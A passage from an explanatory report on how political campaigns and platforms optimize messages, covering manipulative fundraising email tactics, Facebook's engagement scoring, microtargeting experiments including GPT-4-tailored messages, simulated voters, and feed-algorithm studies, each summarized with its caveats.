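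Three of the tactics deceive the reader through the inbox itself. A sender can, for example, fill in the "from" field so that an email looks like part of a conversation already under way. The median active sender used such tricks 5% of the time. The remaining tactics, which include sensational clickbait, are not directly deceptive but exploit curiosity or put pressure on the reader. The median active sender used these 37% of the time. Once people opened an email, they might find further deception inside, such as misleading claims that someone would match their donation. (Some campaigns also used donation forms with the box for a recurring gift already checked.)

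*New research project reveals manipulative practices in political emails*, a summary of an earlier version of the study by the research institute GESIS, reports that most emails used at least one of the six tactics. The median sender in that version used them in only 43% of its emails, so the organizations that sent the most email probably relied on them more than the rest. Fast Company reported that campaigns at all levels and in both parties used the tactics, which makes it hard to blame one party's consultants or donors.

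The evidence shows that testing and manipulation occurred together in these emails. Testing plausibly made the manipulative tactics more common, but the size of that effect is unknown. Mathur and colleagues compared emails they had collected in different parts of the country and found senders running tests. But they could see only the emails that arrived, not which versions won or what senders would have written without tests. Campaigns also copy each other and hire the same consultants, so a tactic could spread among senders who had never tested it.

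We may be able to learn something about the writers from the gap between 5% and 37%. If deceptive tricks get more emails opened, a sender who cared only about opens would use them constantly. Perhaps the tricks don't work very well, or perhaps most campaigns are unwilling to use them.

A campaign that counts donations learns about the people who gave, but much less about those who felt cheated and stopped reading without unsubscribing.

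### Facebook's points for comments and shares

Upworthy and the fundraisers ran their own tests. Political parties and publishers on Facebook got a score for each post even if they ran no tests, because the company's ranking system decided how many people would see it.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to explain how the company scored these interactions. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

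Suppose a party's post about childcare gets 300 likes and no comments, while another post mocks an opponent, gets 40 likes and starts a quarrel with 20 significant comments. Before any adjustment, the first post earns 300 points and the second earns 640.

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and predicted that they would spend less time on Facebook. The documents showed that a fall in comments, likes and reshares through 2017 was another motive. By the company's own measures, the change worked. Time spent fell, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. However, many of the users Facebook surveyed in the summer of 2018 felt that their feeds had become worse.

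Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that fall that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's successes, a list of things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed relied on Facebook for many of its readers, and its overall traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had reasons to complain besides the quality of public debate.

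Political parties said much the same. In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new algorithm had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. The researchers wrote that these parties claimed to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works.'" The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

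Outside data support only part of this account. For a Washington Post story carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), the analyst Dominik Batorski examined Polish parties' official pages. Before 2018, a mix of positive and negative posts had done well, but afterward negative posts were more likely to be shared widely. However, Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned more negative when it lost power in 2015, well before the ranking change, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski could not see the unofficial pages where much of the fighting took place. His data suggest that the reward for attacks increased, but parties also had their own reasons for attacking or not.

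Evidence from the United States has similar limits. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles on divisive topics had increased and angry reactions dominated many pages. It cautioned that such content might have increased without the change. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages. Republican posts doubled their total shares relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, although Democrats posted more often. The researchers said the ranking change may have been responsible. The timing fits, but Facebook changed the ranking for everyone, so there is no control group.

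The parties' complaint was that Facebook's ranking rewarded them for attacking each other. Facebook's spokesman replied, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." The company pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. This is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook caused polarization, which researchers have since examined by experimenting with people's feeds, but it doesn't address the parties' complaint. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, came closer to addressing it when he told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimization.

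Facebook did change some of the weights. In spring 2020, it reduced the boost for civic and health posts that its system predicted long chains of users would reshare. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change widely if it materially reduced interactions. By October 2020, according to Stars and Stripes, Facebook had also cut the value of an angry reaction from five points to zero. The far-right Confederation party, which had done well under the old weights, said a year later that it had not noticed much difference.

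### How people learn from likes

The Spanish parties had professional staff to work out what got engagement, but anyone who posts on social media sees a count of likes and shares. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues asked whether these counts teach people to express outrage. They trained a classifier to recognize moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. They then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people.

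When a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual one day, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The estimate adjusts for the user's followers, how often they tweeted and how much outrage they had expressed that week. Brady and colleagues acknowledge these data can't prove that the likes and shares caused the extra outrage.

Two experiments, each with 120 people, used an imitation of Twitter. Participants repeatedly chose one of two political tweets to post, one outraged and one neutral, and tried to collect as many likes as possible. In one experiment, outrage earned more likes on average, and participants chose it more and more often over 30 rounds. In the other, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to choose those at least as readily. This suggests that people learn to post whichever kind of tweet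 earns more likes, whether or not it expresses outrage.

Participants were influenced by other people's tweets as well as by likes. Before the first round, they scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. Those who had seen mostly outrage tended to choose an outraged tweet even before they had received any likes. On real Twitter, users in ideologically extreme networks also expressed more outrage and responded less to likes, although people who express more outrage may also be more likely to follow extreme users. Once a style is normal in a group, people may keep using it without much reward.

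The experiments isolate the effect of reward better than any study of real posts could. But they asked people to maximize likes, which is not everyone's aim on social media, and they used tweets written by others. The experiments show that people can learn from likes, but the 2% to 3% figure is a better guide to how much they do in practice.

Politicians have more reason than most people to want an audience. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) scored 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress from 2009 to 2019 on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a reader is more likely to find the tweet rude or disrespectful. The average score rose 23%, from 11.8 to 14.5. Some of the increase came from ruder politicians replacing politer ones, but most of it seems to have come from politicians changing how they wrote. When the researchers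 compared politicians only with their own earlier tweets, the yearly increase was about 30% smaller.

To see whether likes and retweets encouraged this, Frimer and colleagues went through each politician's tweets 50 at a time and fitted the equation

future incivility = *a* × past incivility + *b* × reward + error

where past and future incivility are the averages of the last 50 and next 50 tweets, and the reward is how steeply likes rose with incivility in the last 50. A positive *b* means that politicians became ruder after rudeness had paid off, beyond what their past rudeness would predict. It was positive for likes and for retweets.

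A heated controversy could produce the same pattern without any learning. If a fight over a Supreme Court nominee lasts for weeks, followers may reward angry tweets at the start and politicians may have more to be angry about later. But if politicians had simply become angrier, their speeches and debates should have become less civil too, and Frimer and colleagues found no rise in incivility in floor speeches between 1995 and 2020 or in presidential debates between 1976 and 2016. Ordinary Americans on Twitter also became 28% ruder over the decade, however, so politicians may have been adopting the platform's norms as well as responding to their own likes.

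### The same message under different measures

When messages are selected by clicks, negative words have a small but consistent advantage. The Swayable tests of campaign ads, which measured persuasion, found no consistent advantage for attacks, and Future Forward's tests in 2024 suggested that purely negative ads barely helped Harris. Whether a campaign that tests its messages drifts toward negativity therefore seems to depend on which measure it uses.

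However, Robertson and colleagues had more than 50,000 headlines, while the Swayable archive has only 617 ads. If attacking an opponent made an ad 2.3% more persuasive, an ad with a 1.2-point effect would gain less than 0.03 points, which no analysis of 617 ads could detect. The persuasion tests are evidence against attacks having a large, consistent benefit, but they can't rule out one as small as the increase in clicks.

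Engagement, too, can be measured in different ways. The American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (2023) describes research on 600,000 reading sessions, which found that anxious, exciting and hopeful language kept people reading an article they had opened, while sad language made them stop. At Upworthy, sad words had raised clicks and fearful words had lowered them. The two studies used different texts and readers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a publisher who counts clicks could end up with quite different articles from one who counts reading time.

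Reactions on Facebook do not consistently favor negative news. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, analyzed 6.1 million posts by 97 news organizations in six countries between 2020 and 2024. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no overall difference in shares. Batorski had earlier found that negative posts by Polish parties did well, but this study covers news outlets, and most of its posts date from after Facebook stopped giving points for angry reactions. It also compares posts about different events, whereas the Upworthy tests compared headlines for the same story. People may react less to bad news in general and still be more likely to click on a given story when its headline is negative.

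People can even dislike messages that get many likes. Frimer and colleagues asked people outside Twitter to judge politicians' tweets and found that the more likes a tweet had, the less these judges tended to like it. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers advise politicians against incivility because people find it distasteful and do not want to hear more from those who use it.

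They propose reach as the explanation. People retweet rude posts partly because the posts are entertaining, and every retweet brings new readers. A rude tweet seen by 100,000 people and liked by 1% of them gets 1,000 likes, while a polite one seen by 10,000 and liked by 5% gets only 500. A politician who goes by the totals will write more tweets like the rude one, even though readers were five times as likely to like the polite one.

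## Audience models, from voter files to simulated voters

Sending everyone the winner of a message test makes sense if the same message works best on everyone. If not, a campaign could persuade more people by sending each person the message that works best on them. It can't test every message on every voter, so it needs an audience model to predict voters' responses from what the campaign knows about them.

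### From a voter file to a prediction

American campaigns usually start with the voter file, a list of registered voters that shows their age, their address and which elections they voted in. They add consumer data, such as purchases and subscriptions, and use data that advertising platforms hold. *The role of digital marketing in political campaigns*, which examined the 2016 election, counts Google, Facebook, ad agencies and "data clouds" among the main providers of targeting tools. The advocacy group Privacy International says campaigns also use such data to decide where to hold rallies and which areas to focus on.

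Voter files describe voters but don't show how a message will affect them. To learn that, a campaign can run a survey experiment and look for patterns in the answers. For *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) built a small model this way during the 2020 election. Some respondents saw one of five anti-Biden ads, chosen at random. An algorithm used their answers to model how a person's characteristics and the ad they saw together predicted their opinion of Biden, then picked ads for other respondents.

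Let *x* stand for what the campaign knows about a person, and *g*(*j*, *x*) for the predicted persuasive effect of message *j* on people with those characteristics. The campaign sends each person the message with the highest *g*(*j*, *x*). Compared with sending everyone the best single message, and assuming the predictions are right, it gains:

gain from targeting = average over people of [max over *j* of *g*(*j*, *x*)] − max over *j* of [average over people of *g*(*j*, *x*)]

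In the library campaign, the homework message had an average effect of plus one point and the cost message plus three. Suppose half the residents are parents who rent and half are homeowners without children. The homework message moves parents by plus four points and homeowners by minus two, while the cost message moves parents by plus two and homeowners by plus four. Sending each group its better message has an average effect of plus four points, one more than sending everyone the cost message.

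Now suppose that parents are easier to persuade with either message. The homework message moves parents by two points and homeowners by zero, while the cost message moves parents by four and homeowners by two. The averages are the same as before, but the cost message is now better for both groups, so the campaign gains nothing by matching messages to people. Differences between people help a campaign choose messages only when they change which message is best. The campaign could still use the model to direct more of its budget to parents.

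More data about each person can also make the choice worse. With 5,000 people per message, the standard error of each effect in the library test is about one point. Dividing residents into 16 equal groups by four yes-or-no characteristics raises the standard error within each group to about four points. Many messages will then win by chance, and the winner's curse will apply to each group separately. Good models reduce this problem by pooling information across groups, but they still need many respondents to detect small differences.

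### How much targeting adds

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested whether some groups respond more than others to political ads, using 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The ads moved vote intention by an average of 0.7 points. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. This suggests that targeting would add little, at least in a presidential race. But even this study could not measure small differences well. In one analysis, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.1 points with a standard error of 1.0, so the true gap could have been zero or several times the average effect.

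Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues measured the gain from targeting directly in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). MIT News describes the design in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 people first saw either basic information or one of many video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income. The researchers trained a model on the results, then assigned more than 5,000 new people to a control group or to one of three strategies: a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad the model picked for them.

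The targeted ads were about 70% more persuasive than the best single ad, a demanding comparison because that ad had already won a test. The advantage depended heavily on the issue. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, targeting more than doubled the persuasive effect on immigration, which implies that it did much less on basic income. Targeting by up to four characteristics did no better than targeting by one, such as party, so a campaign could have had the whole benefit without detailed personal data.

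In a second experiment, the model chose which issue each person would see an ad about, instead of choosing among ads on one issue. This targeting did no better than showing everyone a single well-tested ad, although it still beat untested ads. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that political targeting is harder than selling goods online. A seller learns whether each customer bought the product and can keep improving the model, but a campaign rarely finds out whether an ad changed someone's vote.

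*Estimating the Micro-Targeting Effect* (2021), which presents the results of Jacobs-Harukawa's experiment, reports a much larger benefit from targeting, which cut intended votes for Biden by 7.1 points among people who were not aligned with a party and had not yet voted. That estimate comes from a subset of respondents, though, and is about ten times the average effect of the presidential ads in Coppock and colleagues' experiments. Because the control group saw randomly chosen ads, some of the difference may have come from the algorithm favoring ads that worked better on everyone.

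Targeting can also backfire when the data are wrong. Yale Alumni Magazine describes an experiment in which a fictional candidate promised to represent Latinos in Congress. Latinos rated the candidate about the same as when they read a general promise to help the middle class. Non-Latinos who read the targeted promise rated the candidate about 25 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than those who read the general one. On those numbers, any targeting errors would lose the campaign votes, because correctly targeted messages would gain none to offset them.

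### Tailoring with a language model

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues' model chose among finished ads, but a language model can write a new message for each person. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested how persuasive such messages are, using GPT-4 and 8,587 Americans. Participants gave ten details about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. For most participants, GPT-4 received between one and nine of these details and wrote about 200 words in favor of a position on one of four issues. Others read a GPT-4 message written without personal details or tailored to false ones, and a control group read no message.

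The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the general ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be chance. Each extra personal detail added 0.13 points, also indistinguishable from zero. On sanctions against China, the tailored messages clearly did worse, moving opinion by 7.29 points compared with 11.94 for the general message. Hackenburg and Margetts called the general message the "best message", but it had not won any test, and a campaign that tested several general messages might have found a more persuasive one.

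This result is consistent with the earlier gains from targeting. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues' model was trained on thousands of people's reactions to the ads, whereas GPT-4 had to infer what would appeal to, say, a religious Republican electrician. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that its inferences may have been poor. Training on human feedback may also pull a model toward the most common view in each group, which would make its tailored messages sound stereotyped. The personal details still affected what GPT-4 wrote. On support for NATO, messages tailored to the right details moved people by 5.62 points, compared with 0.96 for messages tailored to false ones.

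Other work has mostly agreed. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review, concludes that targeted messages rarely beat the single message that is most persuasive across the whole population. In the experiments of *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI messages generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but tailored ones did not do demonstrably better than a generic one. (Tailoring might help more in conversation, where a model can respond to what someone says.)

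*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* is more favorable to targeting. In four studies, people found political ads slightly more persuasive when the style matched their personality. The paper estimates that tailoring would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But the estimate counts people as persuaded if they rate an ad above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale, which is closer to measuring approval than a change of opinion. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of personality-matched ads.

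### What Cambridge Analytica did

Matching ads to personality became notorious because of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. The firm obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never dealt with it. A quiz app collected information about people who took a personality test and about their Facebook friends. A model could learn which likes went with which traits, then estimate the personalities of people who had never taken the test. *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical Psychological Science's "Nuclear Bomb" Moment?* describes reporting that the firm and its parent company, SCL, built psychological profiles of 230 million Americans, and traces the approach to academic work that began with a Facebook app in 2007.

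Alexander Nix, the chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, claimed in 2016 that the firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. Britain's Information Commissioner, who examined the firm's files, reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly familiar ones using widely available technology. The models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but they were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and some people inside the firm doubted them. The commissioner also found no involvement in the Brexit referendum beyond some early inquiries, although the press had linked the firm to the campaign for Brexit.

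None of this measures the firm's effect on votes, which nobody can now measure because no randomly chosen group of voters went without its ads. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) cites research by Matz and colleagues as the first experimental test of the firm's approach. In that research, Facebook users were more likely to click on ads that matched their personality. But clicks measure engagement rather than votes, and the field experiments on campaign contact make a large effect on votes unlikely. There is much stronger evidence that the firm misused personal data than that it influenced voters.

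A campaign may gain more by using targeting to discourage opponents' supporters from voting. *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) reports that advertisers in 2016 used "Martin Luther King Jr." as a keyword to find nonwhite voters and deter them from voting. A browser tool recorded the ads that a panel of Americans saw in the last six weeks of the campaign. Kim and colleagues identified 59,771 suppression ads, some of which urged a boycott or gave false information, and matched panelists' exposure to official turnout records. They concluded that exposure probably lowered turnout.

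The researchers did not assign these ads at random. They matched people on 35 characteristics, but advertisers may have targeted people who were already less likely to vote for reasons the data didn't capture. Kim and colleagues also point out that an average effect near zero can hide effects on the people an ad was meant for, which is true regardless of their estimate. Acronym's 2020 ads may be an example, since turnout seemed to move in opposite directions among Biden-leaning and Trump-leaning voters.

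### When the platform chooses the audience

A campaign that doesn't target anyone still won't reach a cross-section of voters, because the platform decides which eligible users see each ad. Facebook holds an auction among the ads that a user could see and favors those it predicts will be relevant to that user. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent $13,700 on political ads to find out how this affects who sees them (*Ad Delivery Algorithms*, 2019).

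In one experiment, researchers ran three Facebook ads with the same budget and settings, aimed at the same registered voters in North Carolina. Democrats made up 69% of the people who saw an ad for Bernie Sanders, 39% of those who saw one for Trump, and 47% of those who saw a neutral ad encouraging people to vote. The researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to click, which could explain some of the skew, but the skew also appeared in other experiments where they asked Facebook only to reach as many people as possible.

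Showing an ad to people on the other political side cost more. When both ads targeted conservatives, the Sanders ad cost $15.39 per 1,000 showings and the Trump ad cost $10.98. On the first day, the Sanders ad reached 4,772 people and the Trump ad reached 7,588. When both ads targeted liberals, the Trump ad cost more and reached fewer people.

To test whether the difference came only from how users reacted to the ads, Ali and colleagues made three ads that looked identical to users, all with an American flag and a call to register to vote. When Facebook's software inspected the linked pages, it found the Trump campaign's site behind one ad, the Sanders campaign's behind another and neutral information behind the third. Users who clicked any of the ads went to the same neutral page. Delivery was still skewed, and reaching the same number of conservatives cost 1.5 times as much with the apparent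 Sanders link as with the apparent Trump link. So Facebook was at least partly predicting in advance who would want each ad.

The skew was smaller for larger audiences and absent when the researchers targeted lists of political donors, perhaps because Facebook knew too little about those people. The experiments covered only the researchers' own ads on one platform in 2019. Still, they show that a broad audience gives the platform more choice over who sees an ad, which weakens the case that limiting advertisers' targeting would expose voters to a wider range of views.

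Ordinary ad statistics can mislead a campaign that uses them to test messages. The library campaign's warning about locked doors may have won the most clicks partly because Facebook showed it to people who click more often. Unless the platform randomizes who sees each version, a difference in clicks combines the effect of the message with that of its audience. Facebook did not report delivery by political leaning, so a campaign might not notice that its versions had reached politically different audiences.

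### Simulated voters

Campaigns can use language models to simulate voters and question them at any time. A campaign describes a person, perhaps a 43-year-old nurse in Ohio who goes to church and voted for Trump, and asks the model how this person would answer a survey question. Repeating this for a thousand descriptions that together match the makeup of the electorate produces a simulated poll. To simulate a survey experiment, the campaign adds its message to some of the prompts and a placebo to others, then compares the average answers.

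Early results were promising. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a study in which Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave a model descriptions of thousands of real respondents to an election survey. The model's answers matched the respondents' actual votes 90% of the time. But many Americans' votes are easy to guess from their party, and the elections were in the past, so the model's training data could have covered them. Santurkar and colleagues found that such methods worked much better for majority groups, especially white people, than for others. Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied far less than real ones, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

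Predicting the result of an experiment is a harder test, since the model must estimate how a message will change people's answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They prompted GPT-4 to simulate the participants and compared its predicted effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, which matched or exceeded that of human forecasters. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that the archive included unpublished studies, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole result. By contrast, the political practitioners who forecast the effects of 172 messages did barely better than chance.

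A campaign can't assume the same accuracy when it chooses among its own ads. The archive covers many subjects and kinds of experiment, so a model can achieve a high correlation by predicting which kinds have large effects. Suppose the effects in such an archive have a standard deviation of 5 points. Even with a correlation of 0.85, the best predictions would typically be off by about 2.6 points (5 × √(1 − 0.85²)), far more than the standard deviation of about 0.3 points in the true effects of 2020 presidential ads. Errors may be smaller when a model compares similar ads, but confirming that would require a test on similar ads.

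*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* also describes research in which models predicted the results of many economic field experiments but were less accurate when gender, ethnicity or social norms mattered. Commenting on Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' research when it appeared in Nature, the economist Steve Bickley warned against mistaking accurate predictions for an understanding of people.

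The 2026 midterms let researchers test simulated voters on results that no model could have seen. Verasight used a recent OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with Senate races, and finalized its forecasts five weeks before the election. The root-mean-square error in the margin between the parties, a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, was 8.3 points for the simulations and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The simulations correctly predicted nine winners and the polling averages ten.

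Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had an interest in this result, and 14 races are too few to establish a small difference in accuracy. The simulation also started by copying patterns from the last election, as any serious forecast would. Its errors about groups are more useful to know. It usually got the direction of differences between groups right but made them too small, and it did worst on young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, who are often the voters a campaign most wants to persuade. If a simulation also understates how differently groups react to messages, an audience model built on it will miss some of the differences that make targeting worthwhile.

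Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reports that Republicans used Aaru, a company that builds pools of simulated voters for a chosen area, to ask about candidates and issues. Aaru can also test campaign ads by predicting how voters will respond. Another tool, MiroFish, let campaigns load polls and news stories and ask how an event such as the end of the Iran war might affect voters. Democrats were slower to adopt AI, partly because of concerns about privacy and jobs. Republicans who had used Aaru praised its speed, cost and picture of the electorate, but Axios gave no figures on how accurately Aaru predicted the effects of ads.

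Doubts about simulated voters remained at the end of the campaign. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, a trade-press article published on Election Day, Greenwood (2026) allows that simulated respondents may make some useful predictions but stresses that they differ fundamentally from people. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that basic questions about the technology's reliability were still open when researchers met just before the vote.

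In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the researcher Claudio Novelli said the use of simulated focus groups should depend on the stakes. Novelli accepts them for internal brainstorming but not for a decision such as whether a party should join an alliance. Novelli's main worry about simply asking a chatbot to play a voter is that models imitate average people well but outliers badly, and outliers can change other people's minds. A campaign could therefore miss that a message most simulated voters like would anger a small group enough to organize against it.

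### Selecting messages without respondents

Simulation makes it cheap to test thousands of messages, which is also how its errors can do the most damage. A simulated score contains a further error besides the sampling error of an ordinary test:

simulated score = true effect + sampling error + simulation error

Adding simulated respondents costs little and reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce simulation error. If the model wrongly predicts that a message will appeal to pensioners, polling 100,000 simulated pensioners will give the same wrong answer more precisely.

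Suppose a campaign uses a simulation to score 1,000 messages whose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.34 points, as in the presidential example. The simulation's errors have a standard deviation of one point, and sampling error is negligible. By the formula for picking a winner, the top message will appear to beat the average by 3.4 points, but its true advantage will be about 0.35. That is roughly what the campaign gained earlier by testing 20 ads on about 8,000 real people each. A flawed simulation can therefore be useful for screening messages, even though it exaggerates the winner's advantage almost tenfold.

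This calculation assumes that the errors are independent of one another and of the messages' true effects, which is probably wrong. If a model overrates messages full of statistics, most of the top-scoring messages will be full of statistics, and writers who base the next round on them will add more. After several rounds, the messages may be better suited to scoring well in the simulation than to persuading people. Developers who train a language model against simulated audiences face the same risk, with the added problem that training changes the language model itself.

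Releasing the winner won't necessarily expose the mistake, because campaigns rarely learn which ads changed votes. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns' use of technology, raised a further concern with Karpas. If politicians get their idea of public opinion from AI and repeat it publicly, they may influence what people believe their fellow citizens think. Stromer-Galley added that human focus groups never represented the public well either, since they tended to leave out the poor and the rich.

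*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) recommends that when a population has no human benchmark, researchers treat simulated results as hypotheses and test them on whatever small human samples they can get. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data in social science experiments*, develop ways to combine simulated and human responses. In one common approach, researchers get real answers from a small random sample, measure how far off the model's predictions of those answers were on average, and correct its predictions for a larger group by that amount. Poor predictions then make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. The campaign still has to pay for real respondents, and it needs enough of them per message to detect differences of a fraction of a point.

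## Measured effects on public discourse, trust and polarization

People who blame social media and modern campaigning for political division usually combine three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that optimizing messages for engagement changes what people see. The second is that this changes what people believe or how they feel about each other. The third is that message testing is the cause. For example, a feed can fill up with angry posts without making its readers angrier, and if they do become angrier, the reason may have nothing to do with testing.

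Most of the large experiments concern feed algorithms, which only partly resemble message testing. Like Upworthy's editors, a feed algorithm selects by engagement, but it chooses among posts other people wrote and uses predictions about each user instead of randomized comparisons.

### What engagement ranking shows people

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 people in February 2023 with those they would have seen without it. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's algorithmic feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the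 tweet was political, they also said whether it attacked the other side.

Tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Participants also said the political tweets the algorithm selected made them feel worse about their opponents, but they were reacting to a tweet they had just read, so their answers don't measure whether the feeling lasted.

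Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. Yet compared with chronological tweets, participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

Earlier evidence that hostility attracts engagement was weaker. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) that posts about the opposing side received more engagement, but cautioned that this was a correlation. People who enjoy such posts may follow accounts that publish many of them. Milli and colleagues' design reduces this problem because each person's chronological feed already reflected whom they had chosen to follow.

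The mismatch between engagement and approval may come from people replying to posts they dislike. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring for others. They compared these with the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held. Posts from accounts users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted among those posts tended to conflict with users' own, with a correlation of −0.15.

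X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and the Democrats in the study tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. An algorithm that counts an angry reply as interest will show the person more posts to argue with. The study's findings are all correlations, though, and the data on users' own likes, reposts and replies came from only 149 people. Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test.

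Ranking posts by what people say they want would have its own drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets that way, the selection became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might get better results.

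### Three months with a different Facebook feed

Before the 2020 election, Meta agreed to let academics help design experiments on the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one experiment in which a random group of users saw posts in reverse chronological order from September 24 to December 23, while a control group kept the usual algorithm.

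According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), Facebook's chronological feed contained fewer uncivil posts than its algorithmic feed, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But it also contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.

Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* explains that researchers had predicted a chronological feed would reduce polarization over issues. People in the chronological-feed group used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarization or other political attitudes.

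Another experiment by the same team removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news by the end, so resharing had been spreading useful information too. Again, polarization did not change significantly. A commentary in Nature, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023), concluded that the project had shown the limits of trying to depolarize people by changing their feeds.

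However, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its usual feed algorithm around the election that fall, some of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. The published study of the chronological feed did not mention these changes, which altered what its control group saw. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

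The original study found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the share without them would still have been lower than the chronological feed's, but only by about 22% (1 − 0.591/0.76). This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the measures did not cover the whole experiment. A surge in election misinformation could also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

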